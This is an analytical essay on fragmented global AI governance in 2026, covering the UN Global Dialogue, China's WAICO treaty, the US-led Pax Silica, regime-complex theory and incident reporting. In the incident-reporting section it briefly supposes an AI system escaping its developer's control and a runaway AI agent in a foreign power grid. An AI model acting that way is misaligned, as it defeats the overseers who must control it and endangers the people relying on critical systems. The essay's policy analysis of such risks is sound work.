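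The 2026 programme included technical sessions on the security of AI agents and on testing. At the summit, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative for organisations around the world to share methods and resources for evaluating models. China is outside the network of safety institutes, so a UN event is one of the few places where its testers can make such an offer to everyone.

The ITU also launched the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July. The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, was joined in the launch by President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce. The commission's members, about 44 in all, include leaders of countries such as Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, heads of UN agencies, and executives including Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the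 commission gave priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

For Rwanda or Togo, a regular meeting with the companies that sell chips and models may be more useful than a short speech in a plenary. The commission also has some of the right people to discuss frontier AI, but it has chosen a different subject. It gives a few dozen leaders and companies closer contact than other governments get, which is in some tension with the UN's promise to treat all states equally.

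### Is a seat for every state worth the delay?

Tammsaar and López said universality distinguished the Dialogue from all other forums. A Kenyan or Bolivian diplomat did not need an invitation from a host. Several participants in a private Brookings discussion later in July agreed that the Dialogue was the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence the direction of global AI governance. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call it a rare opportunity for countries to cooperate when other chances to do so are quickly disappearing.

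A universal body can also act without a powerful member's support. The United States voted against the panel but could not stop it, whereas its refusal to sign in Paris damaged the summit's statement. But the vote did not give the UN access to American laboratories, so the panel had to work from published research and what developers chose to reveal.

The governments deserve the criticism that they were slow. They took almost 22 months from deciding to start a Dialogue to holding its first session, while Sunak announced and held the Bletchley Park summit within five months. The panel deserves it less, since it wrote a substantial report within five months of its appointment. Its 40 members, from 37 countries, could acknowledge dangers that governments left out of the New Delhi Declaration because they spoke only for themselves.

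In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a roadmap to identify the Dialogue's key priorities and make the process practical and predictable. Six months later, some participants in the Brookings discussion still found the Geneva meeting abstract, and the four areas of convergence contain little that any government would dispute. Universal membership can't be the only cause of this vagueness, because the New Delhi Declaration was no more specific, although about half as many governments endorsed it.

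Participants in the same discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without cooperation between the United States and China on specific problems. One suggested that the UN could act like an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing bodies without writing new rules. That would suit an organisation with universal membership and little money, but those being coordinated would have to agree to follow the UN's lead, and the US government has said plainly that it won't.

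## Groupings led by China and by the United States

Every state has a seat at the UN, and no single state runs it. China and the United States have also each started their own grouping. China's is a treaty organisation based in Shanghai, and the American one is a looser partnership on supply chains.

### From a Chinese initiative to WAICO

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. It set out China's position, so no other government had to sign it. Xi wanted AI to stay under human control and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI,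 and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN framework.

The initiative also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Less than two years later, on 26 July 2025, China proposed an organisation outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang announced it at the World AI Conference, a yearly trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. He warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Sources involved in the plan described it as a response to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide (Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025)).

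Xi promoted WAICO himself at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea. Brookings notes that the United States skipped the leaders' part of that meeting, so he had little competition.

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). His presence gave the organisation some of the UN's prestige, though the UN has no control over it.

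Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July. By November China counted 38 founding members. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) places all of the first 29 in the Global South, which is right for most of them but questionable for Russia and Serbia.

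### What WAICO's members have agreed to

According to Magliveras's (2026) article-by-article analysis of the agreement, WAICO has four purposes: to develop AI that is centred on people and available to all, to expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, to widen access to the technology, and to deal jointly with its risks. It covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, training people, supporting open-source development, and aligning members' governance rules and technical standards.

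A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present for a quorum and should decide by consensus. If consensus fails, a decision can pass with two-thirds of those voting. If all 38 founding members join, a quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. China has no veto under these rules, but it has little need for one because it is the organisation's host and main sponsor.

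WAICO's members take on few obligations. Each pays an annual contribution, on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations, provided the money doesn't distort WAICO's aims. A member can leave with a year's notice but still owes its unpaid dues. Magliveras describes no duty to regulate developers, test models or report accidents. He thinks WAICO could one day adopt binding rules, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore. That is possible, but the functions in the agreement are mostly coordination and sharing.

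WAICO has not properly begun work. Its agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and the Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the first on 6 November. Three days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still talking about getting the organisation running. Magliveras worries about the low threshold, because an organisation with three members could take decisions with only two present. China presumably prefers an early start and expects the others to follow.

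China has made offers that don't depend on the treaty. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). An action plan published the same day covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026)).

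Chinese companies may have more to offer other governments than Chinese diplomats do. The British and American institutes assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it. Chatham House reported in August that it ranked in the top three on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, and cost much less to run than its American rivals. A ministry in Senegal or Indonesia can already use such a model, whether or not its government ratifies any agreement.

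### Pax Silica

The State Department coordinates the American project, Pax Silica, which covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres. Its name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the source of the silicon in chips. Seven countries signed its non-binding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined by January 2026 (Hudson Institute, 2026), and India joined during the New Delhi summit.

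Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the aim of Pax Silica, the US-led grouping, as reducing dependence on China. Ten more signatories joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The new signatories were Panama, Chile, Argentina, El Salvador, Costa Rica, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, the EU and Kazakhstan. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Chile and Argentina mine lithium, and the Panama Canal is a major shipping route. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement, probably because few of the signatories recognise it as a state. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August.

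Little money has gone into it so far. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, for a total of at most $150 million. The funding comes from the Pax Fund, which reuses part of an older American budget for the chip industry. The money will pay for a platform that certifies where chips, minerals and AI equipment come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. By comparison, tens of billions of euros are planned for the Emirati data centre campus in France.

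The June summit also produced the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States signed with 34 other countries. It deals with AI governance much more directly than the supply-chain declaration does. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. The statement extends the position that Michael Kratsios had taken in New Delhi to a wider group of countries.

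### The two groupings compared

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 38 founding members, mostly developing countries; any state may apply | 25 signatories by August 2026, mostly American allies and partners |
| Subject | Access to civilian AI, training, standards and open-source technology | Supply chains for chips, minerals, energy and data centres |
| Money | Members' dues, donations and fees, in amounts the Council has yet to set | Up to $150 million in the first round, from the US government |
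| Legal form | A treaty, in force after three ratifications | A declaration without legal force |
| AI safety | One of four purposes, but not one of the three work priorities that SESEC lists | No role in testing models; the separate AI statement prefers growth to strict regulation |

The treaty provides WAICO with staff, dues and a better chance of outlasting the leaders who founded it, but it doesn't necessarily give China more influence over members than the United States has over its partners. American officials can offer or refuse advanced chips and models without a treaty, which gives other governments a good reason to stay on friendly terms with Washington.

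### The doubts voiced at Brookings

On 23 July, a week after the Shanghai signing, specialists discussed both groupings at the private Brookings dialogue. Speakers saw WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They noted that few senior figures had signed and that few African countries and no Western ones had joined. Some thought China had so far helped other countries build capacity more through open-source models than through diplomatic promises.

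The remark about Africa is hard to reconcile with the organisation's membership. Ten of the 29 founders were African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed eight days after the dialogue. The complaint about commitments is better supported. China's ratification shows that it is serious about the organisation, but members still have very few obligations to one another apart from paying dues.

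Participants were also critical of Pax Silica. Several asked what it had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap, and some thought its funding was small for its ambitions, though likely to grow. Many signatories also wanted assurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. Their concern was reasonable, because the US government had recently held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. A partnership on secure supply is less attractive if the United States might suddenly cut off access.

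### Countries that deal with both

Kazakhstan has signed the founding texts of both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its minister for AI went to Shanghai three weeks after the country joined Pax Silica, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership at the conference the next day. Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China and mines uranium and many industrial metals. Pax Silica probably offers it buyers and investors from other countries, while WAICO offers training, technology and good relations with China. Neither text appears to require it to choose between the two groups.

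Other countries have joined one grouping and work with the other side elsewhere:

- Kenya signed the WAICO agreement and is a founding member of the network of safety institutes, which the United States first chaired. It can learn to test models from one group and get cheap models and training from the other.
- India and the Emirates signed the Pax Silica declaration and also belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and Brazil. Through Pax Silica they hope for American chips and investment, and BRICS gives them a regular meeting with Beijing.
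- Britain helped found Pax Silica and has held its own dialogue on AI with China, which it will need for Andy Burnham's Manchester Compact.

Of the six countries that belonged to GPAI but not to the OECD, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia signed the WAICO agreement, while Argentina, India and Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration. All six still work together on AI in the merged partnership.

### Two camps, or trade and development?

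Some analysts in China and Europe see a contest between two systems of AI governance. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a comparison by a Chinese research institute, which describes the path led by China as open and inclusive and the American path as one of export controls and exclusive blocs. A contributor to CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, sees the same divide but takes the opposite side, arguing that WAICO exists to make China's alternative to "rights-based AI governance" look normal and that Serbia's membership should be a "wake-up call" for Europe. Several participants at Brookings feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as divided between two poles.

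Others doubt that governance is the main purpose of these groupings. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, suggests in the same collection that it might be wrong to start by treating WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms. WAICO's work priorities support her view, since they begin with training and matching suppliers to customers. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the benefits of Pax Silica to the EU as secure chip supplies and new opportunities for European business. If the groupings are mainly economic, they need not disrupt safety cooperation any more than rival trade agreements do. The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel two months after the Shanghai signing, so the groupings did not rule out direct talks.

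For now, both groupings are better understood as economic, because neither tests frontier models or has taken that work from anyone else. But they may still affect safety. WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards, which RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists first in its summary. If members adopt Chinese methods for judging whether a model is safe, any differences between those methods and the safety institutes' will spread to more countries. Some people at the Brookings dialogue thought that American and Chinese standards for AI agents might well diverge. In the American-led grouping, a government that has promised to put growth before strict regulation can cite that promise as a reason to refuse compulsory safety checks.

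Trade in models also spreads their risks. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a government that builds its services on one depends on the tests its developer ran before release. For many WAICO members, that developer will be Chinese. Participants at Brookings named responding to incidents with open-weight models as a specific problem the United States and China could work on together.

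## Do many overlapping forums help or hinder AI safety governance?

Governments now discuss AI in at least ten international forums, including WAICO and Pax Silica, and none of these has authority over the others. Seeds, trade and the climate had many overlapping forums before AI did. Political scientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether this helps or harms cooperation on those subjects, and their ideas apply fairly well to AI.

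### Regime complexes and fragmentation

Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), studied how governments came to treat plant genes as property. They found the relevant rules in five international institutions, including the World Trade Organization, a biodiversity treaty and a network of crop research centres. The institutions partly overlapped, and had different participants and no agreed hierarchy. Raustiala and Victor called such a set a regime complex.

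They expected four things in any regime complex. Negotiators would have to fit new rules around old ones. Governments would seek out the forum most favourable to them, a practice called forum shopping, which Marc Busch has studied in trade disputes. Rules made in different places would contradict one another. And since nobody can renegotiate everything at once, governments would agree on vague wording and sort out the contradictions when they applied it.

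AI governance already has examples of most of these. The EU and the Council of Europe both borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system. Andy Burnham raised frontier AI at the G20 when Britain was about to chair it. The G20's Chapel Hill statement has a sentence on sovereignty that is vague enough that American and Chinese officials can each quote the half they prefer.

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, gave this untidy arrangement a qualified defence. They would have preferred a good single, comprehensive climate institution, but thought governments' interests differed too much to create one. They therefore compared the regime complex with the weak single institution governments might agree on, and argued that the complex had two advantages. Rules could differ between issues and groups of countries, and governments could change one part without reopening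 the rest.

Their example of rigidity was the Kyoto Protocol, the UN's 1997 climate agreement. Kazakhstan tried for more than a decade to join the group of countries that could take part in its carbon markets, but procedural rules kept it out. Keohane and Victor also saw dangers in having many institutions, including gridlock, extra chances to veto, and a race to the bottom as governments shop for the most lenient forum. In the published version of the paper (2011), they saw little reason to hope that the climate regime complex, even if it was the best arrangement available, would cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees.

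Fragmentation is the spread of one policy problem over several forums that differ in membership, rules or aims. Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, sorted it into three types, according to how closely the institutions connect, whether their basic norms conflict and whether the major countries support the same ones:

- **Synergistic:** almost every country belongs to one core institution, and the others fit closely around it. Protection of the ozone layer works this way.
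- **Cooperative:** the institutions connect loosely and some important countries stay outside the core one, but they avoid open conflict. Climate policy was like this when the United States stayed out of Kyoto.
- **Conflictive:** the institutions are largely unconnected, their norms clash, and major countries back different ones. In the case of plant genes, the WTO's agreement strengthens intellectual property rights, while the biodiversity treaty asserts states' sovereignty over the same resources.

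Biermann and colleagues concluded that moderate fragmentation can have both significant drawbacks and significant benefits, while high fragmentation probably makes governance worse.

AI governance has no core institution, so its fragmentation isn't synergistic. The OECD, the G7 and the safety institutes share many members and cooperate. Fragmentation between the United States and China is closer to conflictive, because the two countries back different institutions and disagree about whether global governance of AI should exist. But both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and have agreed to hold a dialogue, so the overall fragmentation is perhaps best described as cooperative, with a real risk of becoming conflictive.

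### The argument over a single institution

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp drew on the history of other international institutions and weighed six considerations to examine whether one global body should coordinate or regulate AI.

One argument for a central body is that it can have more political power. The WTO is so influential that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without a central authority, agreements can also work against each other. For years the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged substitutes that are potent greenhouse gases.

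A single body is also more efficient, because several secretariats duplicate work and poorer states can't keep up with every forum. AI forums also compete for the same scarce machine learning experts.

However, central institutions are slow to build and can be brittle. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but the trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. Once a central body exists, companies can focus their lobbying on it, and if it fails, everything that depends on it fails too.

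A central body also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, but the country later left.

Forum shopping could be an argument for or against centralisation. Rich countries moved intellectual property issues from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners and some governments moved talks on landmines out of a slow-moving forum and got a treaty banning the weapons.

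Coordination could go either way too. Separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO without a master plan, but this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They did not firmly favour either approach, and recommended watching in the meantime whether the forums' rules conflict, whether the forums coordinate, and whether they fill gaps in governance on their own initiative.

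Some of this has since happened. The choice between breadth and depth arose during the two-day Bletchley Park summit, and the UN's long preparation for its Global Dialogue fits the warning about slowness.

António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for a central body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate the most powerful AI. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) considered this premature in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published on the day the Paris summit opened. They preferred a "network of networks", modelled on the internet, in which work can continue in other forums if one stalls. Some efforts would duplicate others, but governments could see which ones succeeded.

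The best evidence for those who favour overlapping forums is that ideas have spread from the G7 to other forums without a central body arranging it. Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers in 2016. The OECD took up the work, and its 2019 principles became the basis for the G20's.

The internet comparison gives Kerry and colleagues' argument only limited support. Data can take another route because the whole network uses common technical protocols. AI forums share little beyond the OECD's definition of AI and a few principles. If a safety proposal stalls in one forum, nothing ensures that another will take it up. Kerry and colleagues also acknowledge that the internet's openness allowed harmful information to spread and that engineers had to add security later.

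### The ten forums compared

| Forum | Membership | United States and China | Subject | Legal force | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit series | No fixed members; 91 endorsers in 2026 | Both attend | Frontier AI at first, now AI in general | None | Whatever the next host chooses |
| OECD and GPAI | 44 countries | United States only | AI principles and policy | None | Policy database and incident monitor |
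| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven countries and the EU | United States only | Conduct of AI developers | None | Companies' published answers |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | The world economy, including AI | None | Whatever the next presidency chooses |
| Council of Europe treaty | Open to its 46 members and others | United States signed but is unlikely to ratify; China is outside | Human rights, democracy and law | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Reports to a conference of the parties |
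| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 193 states; 40 experts on the panel | Both, though the United States voted against the panel's members | All non-military AI | None | Yearly report and meeting, with a review due in the session from September 2027 |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | United States only | Methods for testing AI | None | Joint tests |
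| US–China dialogue | Two countries | Both | Risks, benefits and incidents | None | No public schedule beyond November 2026 |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | China only | Access, training and standards | Treaty, in force after three ratifications | Council and secretariat |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | United States only | Supply chains | None | American-funded projects |

The United States and China both take part in four of the ten forums: the summit series, the G20, the UN and their own dialogue. None of the four has produced a binding rule on AI. In practice, each of the two treaties lacks one of the two countries. So no existing forum binds both countries, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models, and merging some forums wouldn't change that.

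Keohane and Victor suggested six tests for a regime complex: whether its parts fit together, whether anyone can hold them to account, whether members comply with suitable rules, whether the rules are clear, whether the arrangement is stable, and whether it keeps up with scientific knowledge. The parts of AI governance fit together rather well, because so much of the wording comes from the OECD. AI governance does worst on accountability, because most of the texts are voluntary, and on clarity, because governments have never agreed on when a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

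### The 118 states outside seven initiatives

The most widely quoted figures on who is left out come from a 2024 report by the UN's advisory body on AI, which tallied which states had joined seven initiatives outside the UN. These were the OECD's and the G20's 2019 AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty, a 2022 GPAI declaration, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement.

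| Initiatives joined, out of seven | States | Share of the UN's 193 members |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 3.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 7 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 23 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 21 | 10.9% |
| 0 | 118 | 61.1% |

Of the 193 states, 118 are outside all seven. They include 48 of the 54 in Africa, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of the 23 Eastern European states is among them, and none of the 29 in the UN's group for Western Europe and others.

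The finding that seven states joined every initiative is less informative, because it results from which initiatives were sampled. One was a statement by the G7, so only the G7's seven members could have joined all seven. Without that statement, nine states would have joined all six remaining initiatives, namely the G7 members and the two states that had missed only that one.

The seven initiatives are also closely related. The G20 took its principles from the OECD's, GPAI's members had to support those principles, and two of the seven texts come from the summit series. A state outside one of these groups was therefore likely to be outside several. The advisory body left out regional initiatives and the UN's own work, such as two General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, so a state with a score of zero may still have supported all of these.

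A high score also doesn't mean that a state has influence, because signing a text that others wrote counts as much as drafting it. China is important in AI but joined only two of the seven initiatives, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. And counting states gives India and Tuvalu the same weight.

Most governments had no part in the main texts on AI up to mid-2024, and for them being left out was a bigger problem than having too many meetings to attend. Only 54 states, or 28%, had joined two or more of the seven initiatives. The number outside every initiative is almost certainly lower today, since most of the 91 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration had endorsed neither of the earlier summit texts in the sample.

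### Incident reporting: do the definitions converge?

Several forums want governments or companies to report AI incidents, such as a system escaping its developer's control or helping with a cyber-attack. If each forum defines an incident differently, companies will have to file several reports on the same event, and nobody will be able to compare the forums' totals.

| Forum or proposal | Who informs whom | What counts as an incident |
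|---|---|---|
| OECD | The OECD collects press reports for its public monitor | The OECD has a taxonomy, or classification, of incidents |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Companies describe in public how they handle incidents | Officials are encouraging wider use of the OECD's taxonomy |
| UN advisory body's proposal, 2024 | Governments tell one another, voluntarily | Significant incidents that strain or exceed a state's capacity to respond |
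| Manchester Compact proposal | Developers tell governments and the public | Not yet defined |
| US–China channel | Each government tells the other, with no stated duty to do so | Not defined in either published text |

The OECD and the G7 have come closest to a common approach, which is unsurprising because the OECD runs the G7's questionnaire. Brookings reports that California and New York have similarly coordinated their definitions. California's law limits public reporting to four categories of risk. Participants in the Brookings discussion warned that divergent reporting methods would make incidents hard to assess across jurisdictions.

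Neither the Manchester Compact nor the US–China channel has a published definition, so they have not yet converged with each other or with the OECD's work.

However, the forums may not need identical definitions. An algorithm that wrongly denied people welfare payments would belong in a public database but wouldn't require an urgent call to Beijing, as a runaway AI agent in a foreign power grid would. The forums have different purposes, so they can reasonably set different thresholds. They do need to describe incidents in the same basic terms: which system was involved, what it did, whom it harmed and how badly. A company could then write one report, and each forum could take the cases that meet its own threshold.

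The OECD's taxonomy is the obvious starting point, but China is not a member. China may be more willing to accept the same terms through the G20, as it did with the OECD's principles in 2019. Britain could try this through the Manchester Compact.

Incident reporting does moderately well by the three measures that Cihon and colleagues proposed. The plans don't contradict one another, and the OECD and G7 coordinate closely. But none of the five arrangements in the table currently obliges anyone to warn another government quickly about a dangerous incident, which is a serious gap.

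### Two scientific reports with one chair in common

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. Since both groups review the evidence on AI for governments, it is fair to ask whether governments need both.

The two reports overlap to some extent. According to Brookings, both cover job disruption, biological risks, threats to individual autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyber-attacks. Both also find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. Two teams are therefore reading much of the same research and asking a limited number of experts for their time.

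The reports still have different strengths. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on general-purpose AI and looks closely at companies' safety practices, while the UN panel covers more subjects, including language and culture. The panel plans short papers on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. It also reports to all UN members, most of which have no adviser on the International AI Safety Report.

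Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the safety reports had helped different forums converge on the same set of risks. They noted that the reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appear in Chinese AI law. These shared categories make it easier for Chinese and Western officials to discuss risk, though they don't prove that the reports caused the convergence.

The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be, because they share a chair, draw on the same body of research and depend on what developers choose to disclose. If Bengio and his colleagues have misjudged something, both reports may well contain the same mistake. The larger teams around him and the UN panel's other chair, Maria Ressa, reduce this risk, but more separate leadership would reduce it further.

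Having two reports also provides some insurance. Britain houses one secretariat and the UN the other, so a single budget cut or change of government is unlikely to end both reports. American opposition has not stopped either one. Climate policy has had similar overlap. Keohane and Victor note that governments commissioned their own assessments, such as Britain's Stern review, alongside those of the UN's climate panel. On balance, the two AI reports reinforce each other more than they duplicate each other, though sharing their evidence and drafting schedules would save the experts time.

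### Three reasons to keep many forums

The first advantage of having many forums is that governments can try a treaty, a questionnaire, company promises and joint tests at the same time, which makes sense because nobody knows yet which rules for AI work. But governments learn from these experiments only if someone compares the results, and the UN panel found that this rarely happens. The panel's planned paper on governance instruments could therefore be valuable.

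Having many forums also lets governments continue negotiating elsewhere when one forum is blocked. When the United States rejected the plan for an international AI panel at the G7 in 2019, negotiations moved to the OECD and led to GPAI, although GPAI was much weaker than the original plan. The governments that had hoped at the Seoul summit to propose risk thresholds also had other forums to turn to after the Paris summit, but none of these forums has produced shared thresholds.

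The third argument is division of labour. The OECD is good at definitions and data, the safety institutes at testing, and the UN at including everyone. A single organisation would probably not do all of this well. But nobody assigns the work, so several forums take up popular subjects while difficult ones can end up with none. Jobs, skills and investment are now on almost every agenda, while frontier AI has dropped out of the summit declarations.

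### What the crowding costs

Having many overlapping forums most obviously disadvantages small states. The diplomatic calendar for the summer of 2026 ran from the G7 summit in mid-June to meetings of Asia-Pacific ministers in late July. It also included the Pax Silica summit in Washington, three overlapping UN events in Geneva and China's AI conference in Shanghai. Unlike the United States, a country with two officials working on technology can't send a different specialist to each meeting, so it may miss the one where others settle the wording.

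By the UN's count, most small states were outside nearly all of the seven initiatives, so they had fewer meetings to attend than the calendar implies. But they still have to follow decisions that may affect them, and excluding them is a poor way to reduce their travel. A single organisation would also have committees that meet in parallel, as the UN does. Holding events back to back, as the organisers did in Geneva, helps more than abolishing one of them.

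Having many forums could also weaken governments' duties, because a government that dislikes a strict text can point to a looser one, as Burnham may find with the Chapel Hill statement. But most AI texts contain no firm duties to weaken, and a single forum can produce an equally vague text, as happened with the Paris climate agreement. Repetition can also strengthen a promise, as when California's legislators took up the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul.

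The strongest complaint about overlapping forums is that powerful states can choose where to cooperate and avoid the other forums. The United States promoted national control of AI through the G20 while it chaired the group, and China founded WAICO outside the UN. Smaller countries rarely have such choices. Cihon and colleagues point out that the United States led most of the successful efforts to move an issue from one forum to another.

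However, closing the other forums would not necessarily force these states to cooperate, because having many forums only makes it easier to avoid commitments they already don't want to make. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, although it was the main climate agreement of its time. Cihon and colleagues themselves suggest that the real problem may be geopolitical, in which case a new central institution would only add another layer of complexity.

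### Merger, coordination or fixed niches

One remedy is to have fewer forums, as when GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work. A similar merger may be possible for the G7's Hiroshima Process, which depends on the OECD's staff. Other forums are much less suited to merging. WAICO and Pax Silica have different purposes and rival sponsors, and merging the G7 with the G20 would defeat the G7's main purpose, which is to let allies talk among themselves.

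Another option, suggested by a speaker at Brookings, is for the UN to coordinate the other forums. The advisory body had similarly proposed a small AI office close to the secretary-general to link initiatives, and an exchange where standards organisations would compare their work. The exchange would meet a practical need, because these organisations have not agreed on definitions even of terms like "fairness" and "safety". But according to Kerry and colleagues, governments left the exchange out of the Global Digital Compact and simply asked the standards organisations to collaborate.

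The UN would also have to coordinate its own work on AI better. The United Nations report found 27 UN-related instruments on particular subjects that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. It called the UN's responses ad hoc, with no overall strategy. The UN could still help coordinate the forums without authority over anyone, for example by publishing a common calendar and a list of which forum is working on what. The United States would object less to that than to the UN directing them.

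The third remedy is to keep the forums and give each a speciality. In *The AI Summit Series*, an essay written for GovAI before the Paris summit, Velasco proposed that the summits focus mainly on advanced AI, include companies and civil society, and align their agenda closely with the work of the safety institutes. At least six other yearly events, including the G7, the G20 and the World Economic Forum, already competed for leaders' time, so leaders needed a clear reason to attend the AI summits. In Velasco's view, no other major forum focused on advanced AI, and a forum more centred on states could not have secured the commitments companies made in Seoul.

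Specialising would also make it easier for each summit's host to build on the last one, and the summits could help the institutes agree on research priorities and common tests. Velasco wanted organisers to invite representatives of other forums, form partnerships with them and plan agendas around their work. The summits could then leave subjects to the forums that already handle them.

One difficulty is that China doesn't belong to the network of safety institutes. In the later Oxford memo, Velasco and colleagues warn that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China might feel excluded and take less interest. They suggest finding ways for the network to work with countries outside it, and recommend coordinating meeting dates and sharing information with the UN. A summit that brought Chinese testers together with the network's members would do something neither the G7 nor the network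 now does.

Giving each forum a fixed niche is probably the most realistic remedy, because it needs no treaty or new organisation. But hosts would have to resist adding their favourite subjects, which France and India did not do. Britain has complicated matters further by taking frontier AI to the G20, so in 2027 both the Geneva summit in June and the Manchester summit in November could deal with it. Swiss and British officials could avoid duplication by having companies, scientists and smaller states work out in Geneva what a rule on testing or incident reports should contain, then asking the leaders of the large economies to adopt it in Manchester.
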